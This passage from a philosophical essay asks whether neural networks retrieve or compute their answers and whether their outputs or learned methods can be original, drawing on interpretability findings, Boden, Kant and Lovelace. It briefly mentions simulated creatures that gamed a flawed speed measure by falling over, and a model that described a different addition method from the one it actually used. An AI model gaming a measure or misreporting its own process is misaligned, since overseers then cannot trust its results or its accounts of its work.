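The learned-similarity version therefore does not exclude an algorithm. A weighted sum over training examples can describe how the training data shaped a function, even if a network computes that same function by following a fixed series of steps. Someone who argues from Domingos's theorem that networks don't compute their answers needs another premise, such as that the learned similarity is too crude to amount to a general rule.

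That premise may hold for some tasks. Domingos expected networks to fail on inputs far from their training data, as kernel machines often do. Courtois and colleagues found that networks extrapolated perfectly on the simplest problems tested, but when they had to recover a shape from its boundary, they failed on inputs too different from the training set. These results are evidence about what particular networks learned, and they don't depend on the theorem.

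### Random labels and networks of tables

Large networks have room to store their training data, but it doesn't follow that they probably work by retrieving it. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers had that room, even with regularisation, and still generalised when trained on true labels.

*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* discusses one explanation, from work by Saxe and Sodhani. If a network can solve a problem in several ways, the one it learns fastest tends to dominate. A solution that many examples share receives frequent, consistent updates, while a stored label benefits from only one example. The network may still memorise exceptions, but these often affect its answers only near the memorised examples, a pattern researchers call benign overfitting.

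Spare capacity does sometimes favour storing examples. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained transformers on sums and differences of the digits 0 to 9, except the four that combine 5 and 7. A network with about 1,460 weights solved all four held-out problems in all ten attempts at each, while networks with between 5,260 and 10.6 million weights failed every time. But the small network had not learned to add in general, since with numbers up to 19 it got none of the additions right and under 5 percent of the subtractions. With only four held-out problems and 196 in training, the experiment is weak evidence about large language models.

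Storing examples can itself lead to generalisation. Chatterjee's *Learning and Memorization* (2018) replaced the neurons of a network with lookup tables that each read only a few values. A single table of whole pictures could not help classify a new picture, but networks with several layers of small tables could. On tasks derived from handwritten digits and small photographs, they classified new pictures much better than chance and came closer to standard learning methods. Like ordinary neural networks, they improved with depth and could memorise random data while still generalising on real data.

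The size of the tables helps explain this. A table that reads eight values, each 0 or 1, has only 256 entries. With 60,000 training pictures, an average of 234 pictures would share each entry, so a new picture would usually reach entries that training had already filled. A table with an entry for every possible picture of 784 black or white dots would have $2^{784}$ entries, nearly all empty. Many sums also share each entry in the digit table for column addition.

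Chatterjee's networks are not algorithms for recognising digits in the sense that column addition is an algorithm for adding, but they show that proving a system consists of stored entries does not establish how far it generalises. Google DeepMind's point that any network with finitely many inputs can be written as a sum of tables leads to the same conclusion. Generalisation depends more on what each entry covers and how the system combines the entries.

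### Stored programs

In the most widely discussed version of the retrieval claim, models retrieve stored methods rather than stored answers. François Chollet, in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, compares a language model to a database that contains facts and, perhaps primarily, millions of programs. He starts from word2vec, a 2013 system that represented words as vectors. Its developers found that adding one fixed vector turned male nouns into female ones, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". Chollet thinks large models contain far more complicated transformations of this sort, which he calls vector programs.

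On this account, a prompt works like a search query. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" select the program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. A reworded request selects a nearby, slightly different program, which would explain why small changes in wording affect the results. Because the database is continuous, a prompt can also land between programs, so a model can produce more than was in its training data, though not all of it will be accurate. Chollet calls this a mental model and recommends keeping others in mind too. He still used it in December 2024, writing that models "fetch the program that your prompt maps to" (quoted in Sawtell-Rickson, 2024, *LLMs as a Repository of Vector Programs*).

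Kambhampati's claim is less specific about what the model stores. He calls language models "giant non-veridical memories", meaning that what they return isn't guaranteed to be true. PPC Land's *Large language models lack true reasoning capabilities researchers argue* reports that he thinks they do "universal approximate retrieval" rather than principled reasoning. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes generative AI as "information retrieval and synthesis" that works by formula. He doesn't mean this dismissively, since he thinks human culture is also pretty formulaic "and that is OK".

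A stored program that works on new inputs is an algorithm. If a model has learned column addition and the prompt "37 + 48 =" triggers that procedure, one can say that the model retrieved a program, but it still calculated the answer. Chollet's account therefore conflicts much less with the evidence for learned procedures than the word "retrieval" suggests. It leaves in doubt whether a model can put together a program it has not stored.

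Several findings fit this account. Models that give the old solution to an altered puzzle behave as if the familiar wording had selected the wrong program. Ruis and colleagues found that documents showing a method influence a model's answers to many questions of the same type, as one would expect if training stores methods. Addition in Llama 3 fits less well, because each answer comes from many overlapping partial rules. Calling the whole collection a program would tell us little about how the model works.

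### Questions that combine two or three facts

One way to test whether models can combine stored pieces is to ask a question that depends on two facts and have the model answer without writing out any steps. For example, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, one can use the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model could have stored "Austin" directly with "Dallas", since many texts mention both cities. It could have a template for capitals of states containing a given city, with its own table of cities. Or it could look up Texas, then use that to look up Austin.

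The last method needs much less storage. With 1,000 cities in 50 states and 20 facts about each state, such as its capital and its longest river, storing every combination of a city and a fact about its state takes 20,000 entries. Storing the state of each city and the facts about each state takes 1,000 + 50 × 20 = 2,000. Each additional fact, such as the year the capital was founded, would add 1,000 entries to the first design and 50 to the second.

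Anthropic's researchers tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Features for Texas were active between the mention of Dallas and the answer, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Neither a direct link from Dallas to Austin nor a table from cities to capitals would have produced that answer, so the model must have used the state as an intermediate result. The researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have combined the two lookups with a stored association.

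This is good evidence against the idea that the model fetches only finished answers. It is weaker evidence against Chollet's version, because "look up one fact and use it to look up another" could itself be a stored program, with the city and the question about the state as its inputs. To make Chollet's version testable, its defenders would have to say in advance which combinations a model has stored. Otherwise they can explain any success by claiming another stored program.

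Failures on such questions can also be hard to interpret. A model that gets each single fact right 90 percent of the time would get two in a row right about 81 percent of the time and three about 73 percent, even if it combined them perfectly. Testers therefore have to ask about each fact separately and compare the results with those for the combined question. The order of the layers can cause failures too. A transformer goes through its layers once for each token it writes, so it must retrieve Texas before it reaches the layers that supply the capital. If it retrieves Texas too late, it may fail even though it has both facts. Writing "Texas" first would solve the problem by giving it another pass.

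Invented facts allow a stricter test. Researchers could train a model on text that states which region each made-up town is in and, separately, who rules each region, but never mentions a town together with its region's ruler. A correct answer about a town's ruler could then not come from a stored pair of town and ruler. If the training also included other questions that combine two facts, the model might have learned a general program for chaining them. Otherwise, it would have had to combine the two lookups itself.

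## Whether applying a learned rule gives original work or only new instances

A program that adds two random 20-digit numbers will almost certainly work out a sum that nobody has worked out before, because there are about $8 \times 10^{39}$ such pairs, far more than the number of additions all computers have ever carried out. Still, hardly anyone would call the result original. It is a novel instance, meaning a new output produced by applying an existing rule.

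People who call a poem or a proof original usually mean more than that it is new. So even if a network has learned a procedure and does not retrieve its answers, someone could still argue that it produces only new instances.

### New to the maker and new in history

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), Newton's invention of calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first, because it was new to Newton. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. Every historically creative idea is also psychologically creative, but not the other way round. Tests on held-out inputs usually check only whether a result is new to the system. The answer to 100 + 50 modulo 113 was new to the network of Nanda and colleagues, but anyone could have worked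 it out by hand.

Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at new ideas. Combinatorial creativity joins familiar ideas, as in Pegasus, a horse with wings, or Niels Bohr's comparison of the atom to the solar system. The other two depend on what she calls a conceptual space, a set of basic elements with rules for combining them, such as chess, English grammar or a style of music. Exploratory creativity finds something the rules already permitted. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that something previously impossible becomes possible. Her examples include Schoenberg, who dropped the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key, and the mathematicians who gave up Euclid's fifth axiom.

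Boden holds that a creative idea must be new, surprising and valuable. Most psychologists require only that it be new and valuable in some way. The value requirement rules out things like a random string of letters, which is new but worthless. Some philosophers doubt that value is necessary. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that fails because it kills its victims at once, and argue that it could still be creative.

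Other philosophers look at how the maker arrived at the product. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, argue that nothing is creative unless it came from the right kind of process. Someone who calls an arrangement of stones on a beach creative should withdraw the word on learning that waves put them there. Philosophers disagree about what the right process is. Some require that an agent made the product, usually on purpose. Maria Kronfeldner requires that the maker neither copied the idea nor reached it by a mechanical routine. Her two conditions, together with novelty, give a workable definition of original work, but it is hard to say what counts as a routine.

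### An argument that no network is original

The case against networks takes the form of a dilemma:

1. A stored output is not original.
2. If a rule that the system already has determines an output, that output is only a novel instance.
3. Every output of a trained network is either stored or determined by a rule that the network already has.
4. So no output of a trained network is original.

The premise that reproducing a stored output is not original work is nearly right. It holds for whole outputs that a system took from someone else, so a model that recites a famous riddle's solution has done nothing original. It doesn't hold for a system's own work, just as a poem is no less original when its author recites it from memory. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, trained partly on games against earlier versions of itself, so some of what it had stored about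 good moves came from its own play. The premise also can't extend to every stored ingredient, because every poet works with a stored vocabulary.

The premise about rules seems right for the 20-digit sum. It is less convincing for other things that people make under rules:

| Output | What the rules settle | What the maker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two numbers | The whole answer | Carry out the steps |
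| Sentence | Which strings of words are grammatical | Decide what to say, and in which words |
| Fugue | How the voices enter and which notes may sound together | Invent a theme and choose among the permitted notes |
| Proof from fixed axioms | Whether each step is valid | Find steps that lead to the theorem |

Boden gives the example of Dickens's description of Scrooge as "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". English grammar allows any number of adjectives before a noun, so Dickens broke no rule. But if he had only 1,000 adjectives to choose from, there were still $1{,}000^7 = 10^{21}$ grammatical ways to fill the seven places before "sinner", and the rules of grammar don't determine which one to choose.

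A fugue is a piece in which several voices take up the same theme in turn, and the strict style has many rules about which notes may sound together. If these rules left a composer only three allowed notes at each of 200 points, there would still be $3^{200}$, or about $10^{95}$, correct continuations, and most of them would be dull.

In the case of a proof, the rules seem to settle more, since the axioms already determine whether the theorem follows from them. A computer can even find a proof of any provable theorem by listing all strings of symbols, shortest first, and checking each one until it reaches a valid proof. Mathematicians have long known this procedure, which determines a particular proof for every provable theorem. If being determined by a known rule made a proof only a new instance, then the first person to prove a famous conjecture would have produced nothing original whenever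 their proof happened to be the first on the list.

The premise therefore needs a further condition, that the maker got the output by following the rule. Nobody finds long proofs by listing strings. With 100 symbols there are $10^{2000}$ strings of length 1,000, so a mathematician has to choose which steps are worth trying. A computer fast enough to run through the list would find the same proof by a routine, and the theorem would be just as useful. On any definition that depends on the process, the same proof could be original work when the mathematician finds it and only a new instance when the computer does.

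### Size, search, value and surprise

The fugue differs from the sum because a theme has a vast number of correct continuations, while each pair of numbers has one right answer. There are also an enormous number of sums, so the number of possibilities alone does not separate the two. Having many permitted outputs is not enough for originality, since someone who draws adjectives from a hat also ends up with one of $10^{21}$ phrases.

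So the maker has to search and select, but that isn't enough for originality. A computer that looks for a factor of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn rejects 22 of them before it reaches 83, and nobody would call the answer, 83 × 97, original. The numbers to try and the test for success are fixed in advance. The philosopher Berys Gaut similarly argues that someone who acts creatively can't be following an "exact plan", which fixes both the outcome and the means in advance. A plan can be exact in this sense even when the answer is unknown. A person adding two long numbers doesn't know the answer in advance, but does know every step and that the result will be the sum.

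AlphaGo is a harder case. One of its networks had learned from 28.4 million moves by professional players to suggest promising moves, and another estimated the chance of winning from a position. The program then simulated possible continuations, including some that the first network had not recommended, and favoured moves that did well. Marta Halina argues that this search allowed AlphaGo to go beyond its training and made its play creative in Boden's sense. After losing, Lee Sedol said AlphaGo had shown that much human play was less creative than people had thought. AlphaGo's search is also a fixed procedure, but learned estimates determine where it looks next, which makes it more like the mathematician than the program that tries every prime. The rules of Go, however, define what counts as winning, whereas a composer also needs some standard for what makes a fugue good.

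New instances can be very valuable, so value does not separate them from original work. Ada Lovelace gave a good example in 1843 in *Notes by the Translator*, which she added to an article on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed. Several astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for the Moon's motion. Their results differed in sign for 14 of these, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. Lovelace expected the engine to remove the errors of calculation. Correct coefficients would have been new and important to astronomers without being original work by the engine.

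Surprise is a poor test of originality because it depends too much on what the observer knows. The square of 111,111,111 is 12,345,678,987,654,321, which surprises most people at first but is an ordinary product. Programs also surprise their designers. In the 1990s, Karl Sims used a simulation to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, scoring them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. Some of the most successful grew tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed. This unexpected result came from a flaw in his measure of walking, which the creatures came to exploit through random changes and selection. Boden avoids part of this difficulty by tying surprise to the conceptual space, so that an idea surprises most when the existing rules made it impossible. But then surprise no longer helps with the sentence or the fugue, which stay within the rules.

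A fugue seems to differ from a sum both because its rules leave many outputs open and because the composer chooses among them by some standard, without running through a fixed list. These features come in degrees, and in some cases, perhaps including AlphaGo's, it will be unclear whether the work is original.

### Lovelace and Kant on what rules can do

The best-known denial that a machine can be original is in Lovelace's notes. She wrote that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

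Ada Lovelace denied that the Analytical Engine could originate anything, but she thought it could produce new results without limit. Punched cards would tell the engine which operations to carry out, and she pointed out that the cards for one formula cover infinitely many particular cases, including cases nobody had worked out. She even thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitches in a suitable form. On her view, the originality belongs to the people who know the analysis and write the cards. She added that putting mathematics into a form the engine could use would probably give people new insights.

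Lovelace's argument is strong for a machine that people instruct step by step. David Cope's program EMI later composed music in the styles of known composers, and record labels released some of the work by EMI and its successors. If Cope's rules determined every note, it is natural to credit him, as Block credited the programmers for his string machine's puns. But then the music does contain something original, and the question is who contributed it. In a trained network nobody wrote the rule, so the answer depends on where the rule came from. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021) describes how Alan Turing turned the discussion in 1950 to whether computers can "take us by surprise". That is a weaker demand than Lovelace's, since an ordinary calculation can meet it.

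Immanuel Kant's *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) makes a more general argument against rules. Section 46 defines genius as a talent for producing something for which nobody can give a definite rule, so originality must be its first property. Because there can be "original nonsense", works of genius must also be exemplary, meaning that they set a standard for others. Kant argues that every art needs rules, but no rule based on concepts can settle whether a work is beautiful. The artist therefore cannot get the rule from a formula, and nature has to supply it through the artist's talent. He adds that artists do not know how their ideas came to them and can't pass on instructions for having similar ones.

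This fits the fugue well. A dull fugue can obey every rule that a good one obeys, so the textbook rules can't be what makes the good one good. But Kant's standard also excludes Newton. Kant wrote that Newton could make every step from elementary geometry to his greatest discoveries plain to others, so in principle they could have learned to take those steps. He concluded that the greatest scientist differs only in degree from a hard-working apprentice, while Homer differs in kind. Few people today would deny that Newton's work was original. Kant's standard was meant for genius in fine art, and someone who applies it to networks should be ready to apply it to Newton.

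Kant also thought that someone could follow rules and still be original. He held that fine art always contains something mechanical that people can learn, and he mocked those who expect to look like geniuses by throwing off all rules, comparing them to riders who think they look better on an ill-tempered horse than on a trained one. At one point he says that genius supplies only the material and trained talent must give it form. *A New Look at Kant's Genius* argues that this account is incompatible with another in the same part of the book. On both accounts, rules alone are not enough.

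Kant's test is hard to apply to a language model. In one sense the model's developers have a definite rule for everything it writes, since anyone with a copy of the weights can reproduce its behaviour, whereas Kant thought that a genius's skill dies with its owner. But Kant meant the kind of rule a person could learn from, and a person could not learn to write well from the weights.

Gaut argues that rules can leave room for creativity. He separates algorithms, which specify every step and the result, from rules of thumb, which leave the user to judge when and how to apply them. (These rules of thumb are heuristics in a looser sense than the neurons that help Llama 3 subtract, which involve no judgement.) Mathematics students learn to try special cases or look for a related problem, and writing students learn to show instead of tell. These rules make people better at producing new work. Gaut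 also points out that children who learn a language from others absorb its grammar and form new sentences instead of repeating the ones they heard.

Boden challenges the dilemma most directly, because her exploratory creativity consists of finding things that the existing rules permit. Only transformational creativity requires a change to the rules. By her definition, Dickens's phrase is both an instance of English grammar and creative. If she is right, a new instance of a rule can also be original, unless the rule leaves nothing to choose.

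### People also follow laws

A defender of the dilemma can answer that grammar did not determine Dickens's phrase, but a network's weights, together with the prompt and any random numbers used to choose tokens, do determine its output. If the whole network counts as the rule, every output just applies a rule that already existed.

But the same reasoning may apply to people. If the laws of nature determine what happens in a brain, then Dickens's brain and circumstances determined his phrase. Some philosophers accept this consequence. Carl Hausman held that nobody could predict or explain a truly creative product from earlier events, even in principle, so nothing causally determined can be creative. Kronfeldner replies that this would make every creative act a kind of miracle. People call ideas creative because they are new to the person or new in history, and a fully determined idea can be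 new in either way. In her view, creativity rules out only two kinds of cause, copying and routine.

Whether a network wrote a phrase by routine depends on the particular mechanism that produced the phrase. The network performs the same kinds of multiplication for every token, but this is true of everything it writes, good or bad, so it doesn't show that all its processing is routine. Dickens's nerve cells also fired by the same chemistry in every sentence he wrote. Millière and Buckner's warning against re-description applies here too.

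The usual defence of human originality is that a person can judge a rule and revise it. Schoenberg could decide that the rule about keys no longer served his music, while a pocket calculator can't decide anything about carrying. This difference is real, but it does not support the dilemma's premise about rules. If Schoenberg's judgement also followed laws, then a system whose every output follows from laws can still be original, and what matters is the ability to judge and revise rules. If his judgement did not follow laws, the defender needs Hausman's much stronger claim.

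The reply is also too demanding if it requires every original work to revise the rules. Dickens did original work without changing the rules of grammar, presumably by considering phrases, rejecting some and keeping others. The chemist Linus Pauling said something similar about science, that one must have many ideas and learn which to throw away. Judging one's own outputs is a smaller achievement than judging the rules, but it may be enough to make the sentence and the fugue original.

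Paul writes in *Historical Treatments of Creativity in the Western Tradition* that Kant's genius must receive original ideas passively and yet be active in the same process, because she deserves praise for them. People who think creativity requires an agent may therefore deny, for reasons unrelated to rules, that networks are creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats agency as the one condition that current programs do not seem to meet, since people still praise or blame the makers for what the programs produce.

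### Several procedures at once

The premise that every output is either stored or determined by a learned rule looks weakest when a network uses several procedures together. Suppose a model explains a sum in a rhyming poem. It needs ways to add, find rhymes and keep the metre, and it might have learned a procedure for each in training. These procedures limit the poem but don't determine it, since many poems could include the correct total, rhyme and keep the metre.

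There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five procedures from 100, before counting the ways to arrange them. A network could have learned five procedures separately without using them together. Its first output from combining them would be new in a way that goes beyond putting new numbers into an old formula, and it would resemble Boden's combinatorial creativity.

The dilemma seems convincing because "rule" changes its meaning from one premise to the next. Someone can defend the premise that rules determine every output by saying that the network must also have a rule for combining its procedures. That is true if "rule" means the whole network, but then it is doubtful that applying a rule gives only new instances, for the same reasons as with people. If "rule" means something narrower, such as a method of adding or a rule of grammar, applying it plausibly gives only new instances wherever the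 rule leaves nothing open, but there is no good reason to think that such rules determine every output.

Combining learned procedures does not by itself make a network's output original, because the combination can be as routine as adding. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas can look up the state and then its capital, but the question already determines both lookups and their order. Readers also cannot tell whether work is original from the output alone. In many psychological studies, experts rate the creativity of stories or paintings in their field, but they could give high marks to a good story that a model had copied from an obscure source they did not know.

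It also matters whether the user or the model chose the combination. If a user asks for a poem about Kekulé's benzene ring in the voice of a tax inspector, the user has combined chemistry, verse and tax inspection, and the model has to make the combination work. If the user asks only for a poem and the model comes up with the tax inspector, the model did more of the combining, unless it took the idea from a poem in its training data.

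## Whether a learned procedure can itself be original

The sum 100 + 50 modulo 113 is just another sum, but the method a system uses to work it out might be original. Nanda and colleagues trained their network only on sums like this one, and it learned to do them by adding angles on circles, although the training data contained no angles or circles. Someone could therefore argue that acquiring a procedure is more than producing a new instance, even if the procedure itself produces only new instances.

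### From sums to a method

The argument goes like this:

1. Every training example was a pair of numbers together with their sum modulo 113.
2. The trained network uses the trigonometric method.
3. The examples do not contain this method.
4. A system that only recombined its examples could not end up with a method that they do not contain.
5. So the network did more than recombine its examples.

Nobody disputes the claim about the training data, and the ablations by Nanda and colleagues are strong evidence for the claim about the network. It is less obvious that the examples don't contain the method, because data can contain a pattern that nobody has stated. The sums determine the answer for each pair of numbers but not how to find it, since networks trained on the same task have learned different methods, such as the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms.

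If recombining means joining, swapping or adjusting stored answers, it could not have produced the method. At frequency 14, for example, the network represents the number 100 partly by the cosine −0.768, which is not part of any training sum. A system that recombined stored answers would also have to keep them, but Beckmann and Queloz report that models typically do the opposite in grokking, becoming less complex internally as they move to the general method. Researchers measure this complexity by, for example, how short a description of the model can be.

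If "recombining" is defined broadly enough to cover any weighted sum over training examples, as in Domingos's theorem, the network may well have recombined its examples. But recombining in that sense includes learning a general rule, so it is no longer a reason to think less of the result.

The argument shows at most that the network did not copy its method, which is only one of Kronfeldner's two conditions for original work.

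### Old mathematics

The trigonometric identities behind the method are centuries old, but the network had no access to them. The method could therefore be psychologically creative in Boden's terms, even if it was not new in history.

A defender might go further and claim that the complete method was also new in history. McCracken and colleagues had to introduce a new term, "approximate coset", to describe what the neurons respond to. With a modulus of 66, a neuron with frequency 11 has the same value at every multiple of 6, because its wave repeats every six numbers. These multiples form a coset, a standard notion in algebra and the kind of set that the Chinese Remainder Theorem combines.

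Because the modulus 67 is prime, there are no such exact sets. A neuron with frequency 11 that peaks at 0 has the value 1 there, about 0.996 at 6 and about 0.982 at 12. Its values are nearly the same for numbers six apart, and a run of such numbers is an approximate coset. The networks use these approximate cosets where the textbook theorem needs exact ones.

This is weak evidence that the method was new in history. The term is new, but number theorists already studied very similar sets, called Bohr sets. People also would have had little reason to write the method down, since subtracting 113 is far easier. The case for originality therefore has to rest on the method being new to the network.

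### A method chosen by the training rule

The designers chose the network's layout and the training rule that adjusted its weights, so the method may be theirs. There is good evidence that these choices affect which method a network learns. The networks that learned the pizza method had attention weights fixed in advance so that every position counted equally. Such an attention head can only average the two numbers, which is how the pizza method begins. The networks that learned the clock method could adjust their attention weights in training.

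Mathematics can sometimes show which method is best by a given standard. For a simple network like Gromov's, theorists proved that a solution with every available frequency (56 for a modulus of 113) gives the largest margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong one. Other researchers have connected the tendency towards large margins with grokking in similar networks.

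The reply is that the training rule only scores answers and contains nothing about circles or frequencies. Similarly, a teacher who marks only a pupil's final answers has not taught the method the pupil comes up with. Beckmann and Queloz make a related point about language models, whose internal features nobody explicitly programs. Like other philosophers before them, they treat training as a form of selection, which can give an internal state a function that no designer assigned.

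But a pupil thinks of a method and tries it, whereas a training program calculates the change to every weight from the errors. The network does not generate methods for the program to choose between. The network and training program produce the method together, and every step of that process follows a fixed recipe. This makes it hard to meet Kronfeldner's condition that the maker must not use a mechanical routine, and I think it is the most serious objection. A defender can answer that the recipe does not fix the method in advance, while the routine for adding two long numbers leaves nothing open. That difference is real, but it is not clear that it is large enough to satisfy the condition.

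It would also be odd to give the designers all the credit, because they did not know what they would get. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation. Researchers have also been wrong about which methods networks learn. After Nanda and colleagues decoded modular addition, another group proposed a general scheme that was meant to also explain how networks learn to combine permutations (reorderings of a list). McCracken and colleagues recount that Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different method, based on cosets.

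Nobody devised these methods for the networks, whereas the programmers of Block's string machine had thought of every pun it made. This is a reason not to treat the networks' designers as the methods' authors. But the fact that people didn't foresee a method doesn't make the network its author, since people can't foresee the result of a long multiplication either.

### A method that nobody sought

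The network was not searching for a method, and nothing in it registered that it had learned one. In *Beyond Stochastic Parrots*, a thesis on whether language models can be scientifically creative, Moody (2025) distinguishes creative products, which are new, valuable and surprising, from creative producers, which make such products with flair.

The trigonometric method can reasonably be called a creative product. It was new to the network, it gives the right answer to nearly every held-out sum, and few people would have guessed that a network adds this way. The case for calling the network a creative producer is much weaker, because the network made no judgements about what it was making, and flair may require some.

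A mould produced penicillin long before Alexander Fleming noticed its effect on bacteria in 1928, but people don't say that the mould discovered it. People often find things they were not looking for, and they count as discoverers because they recognise that they have found something. Similarly, a network learned a method for modular addition, but it was Nanda and colleagues who recognised the method when they worked it out from the weights.

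Beckmann and Queloz write that a model like this one "discovers" a compact circuit. The word is accurate if it means that training produced a circuit nobody had supplied. Giving the network the sort of credit Fleming gets would need a further argument. The objection therefore succeeds against calling the network a discoverer, but the method is just as new even though no one was looking for it.

### Methods described in the training text

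A language model is different because its training text contains school lessons on carrying, worked solutions and computer programs. Ruis and colleagues found that the documents influencing a model's answers about slopes included the formula written as code. If a model learns to calculate slopes from such documents, its method is no more original than that of a student who learned it from a textbook.

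Still, a model can learn to describe a method without using it. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in school, but it had used a different one. The explanations of addition in its training data seem to have taught it what to say about addition more than how to do it. Induction heads are a clearer case of a procedure learned without a description, since they also formed in a network that Singh and colleagues trained only on images and labels.

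So the argument about modular addition may apply to some of the mechanisms inside language models. But it depends on the claim that the training data do not contain the method, which is easy to check for a list of sums and nearly impossible to check for text from all over the web. Even Claude's two paths resemble the advice people give to check a sum by estimating its size and looking at the last digit.

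Researchers could test this by training small models on text with the explanations of a method and the worked steps removed, leaving only questions and answers. If a model still learned the method, it would have done so without being taught, as the modular addition network did.

### Chomsky's two kinds of creativity

In *Current Issues in Linguistic Theory* (1964), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished rule-governed creativity, which leaves a language unchanged, from creativity that changes its grammatical rules. Rule-governed creativity lets speakers make and understand sentences that are new to them. From "it rained" they can form "Ann knows that it rained" and then "Ben doubts that Ann knows that it rained". With ten names and ten verbs, each layer multiplies the number of sentences by 100, so five layers give ten billion.

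Rule-changing creativity alters what the rules allow. English speakers joined "snow" to the end of "Armageddon" to make "snowmageddon", and "-mageddon" became an ending they could attach to other nouns. One speaker cannot complete such a change, because others have to adopt it. Chomsky did not develop this half of the distinction, and it later dropped out of his work.

*Two Ideas of Creativity*, a chapter of the book *The Linguistics Delusion*, objects to the way linguists use the word "creative". It argues that if producing endless new sentences from fixed rules is creative, then doing sums is too. In ordinary use, an activity is creative when its future products go beyond what one could predict from its past ones. The linguist Geoffrey Sampson calls the first kind F-creativity, for fixed, and the second E-creativity, for extending. By this standard, the modular addition network is only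 F-creative.

But E-creativity may be rare even among people. In *What, If Anything, Is Linguistic Creativity?*, Bergs (2019) discusses snowclones, which are phrases with slots to fill, such as "X is the new Y", and coercion, in which a sentence pattern forces a word into an unusual role, as in "she sneezed the napkin off the table". Bergs counts both as F-creativity, to varying degrees, and finds pure E-creativity only in aberration, where a speaker departs from the rules. If models can't be original because they don't change rules, then much of the human wordplay that people admire isn't original either.

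### Changing rules with fixed weights

Once training ends, a language model's weights normally stay the same while people use it. If its rule is the complete set of weights, it can't change its rule. But a model can follow different rules with the same weights, because the prompt can contain a rule. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $r$ for a rule in the prompt and $x$ for the problem. The answer is

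$$y = f_\theta(r, x).$$

When someone tells the model to add in base 9, the rule $r$ changes but the weights $\theta$ do not. If the model then answers 27 + 62 with 100, it is following the changed rule, much as a computer runs a new program on the same circuits. But the user made the change, and base 9 is an old idea.

For the model to make the change, the new rule would have to be its own output. Given a situation $c$ in which nobody states or asks for a new rule, it would first produce one and then apply it:

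$$r' = f_\theta(c), \qquad y = f_\theta(r', x).$$

Fixed weights do not rule out a model devising a new rule. Even if the weights determined the rule, Schoenberg's brain may have determined his in the same way. In practice, the model's rule lasts only as long as the text that contains it, unless the model saves it in notes or its developers train on it.

*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* instead separates productivity, the ability to generate new structures by rules, from creativity, and argues that discussions of language models often confuse the two. Creativity here means using that ability in ways that are often new and suit the situation, but that no identifiable stimulus determines. In *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, Carchidi traces this idea through Chomsky to Descartes, who used it in a test for whether other beings have minds.

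This standard doesn't require anyone to change a rule, so Dickens can meet it with ordinary grammar. The model that adds in base 9 fails it because the prompt supplied both the problem and the rule. Choosing its tokens more randomly would not help, since random variation doesn't depend on the stimulus but doesn't tend to suit the situation either.

### What a self-made change would look like

Suppose researchers train a model on text that uses only base 10 and never mentions another base, and then ask it to record counts of up to 200 on a row of eight on-off switches. Base 10 does not fit, because a switch has two positions and a digit has ten. A tally with one switch per item can only count to eight. But if the model carries at two instead of ten, eight switches can show every number up to 255. Five becomes 101, three becomes 11, and their sum is 1000.

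A model that came up with this would have changed a rule itself, provided that the researchers could show several things:

- It had been using the old rule, and the training text did not contain the new one.
- The prompt did not hint at the change, beyond setting a problem that the old rule could not solve.
- It gave up the old rule because of that problem, and did not hit on the new one while trying rules at random until an automatic check accepted one.
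- It went on using the new rule for later sums without a reminder.

Binary numbers are old, so the change would be new only to the model, but that would be enough to answer the question about fixed weights. A change no one had made before would be more impressive but harder to verify, because someone would have to search everything people have written.

The shorthand that ARC Prize found in GPT-6 Astra's notes on its games comes closer to this than adding in base 9 does. The model made up the notation, and the notes kept it available from one turn to the next. But inventing an abbreviation does not replace a rule the model already used, and its training text almost certainly contained many examples of people inventing abbreviations.
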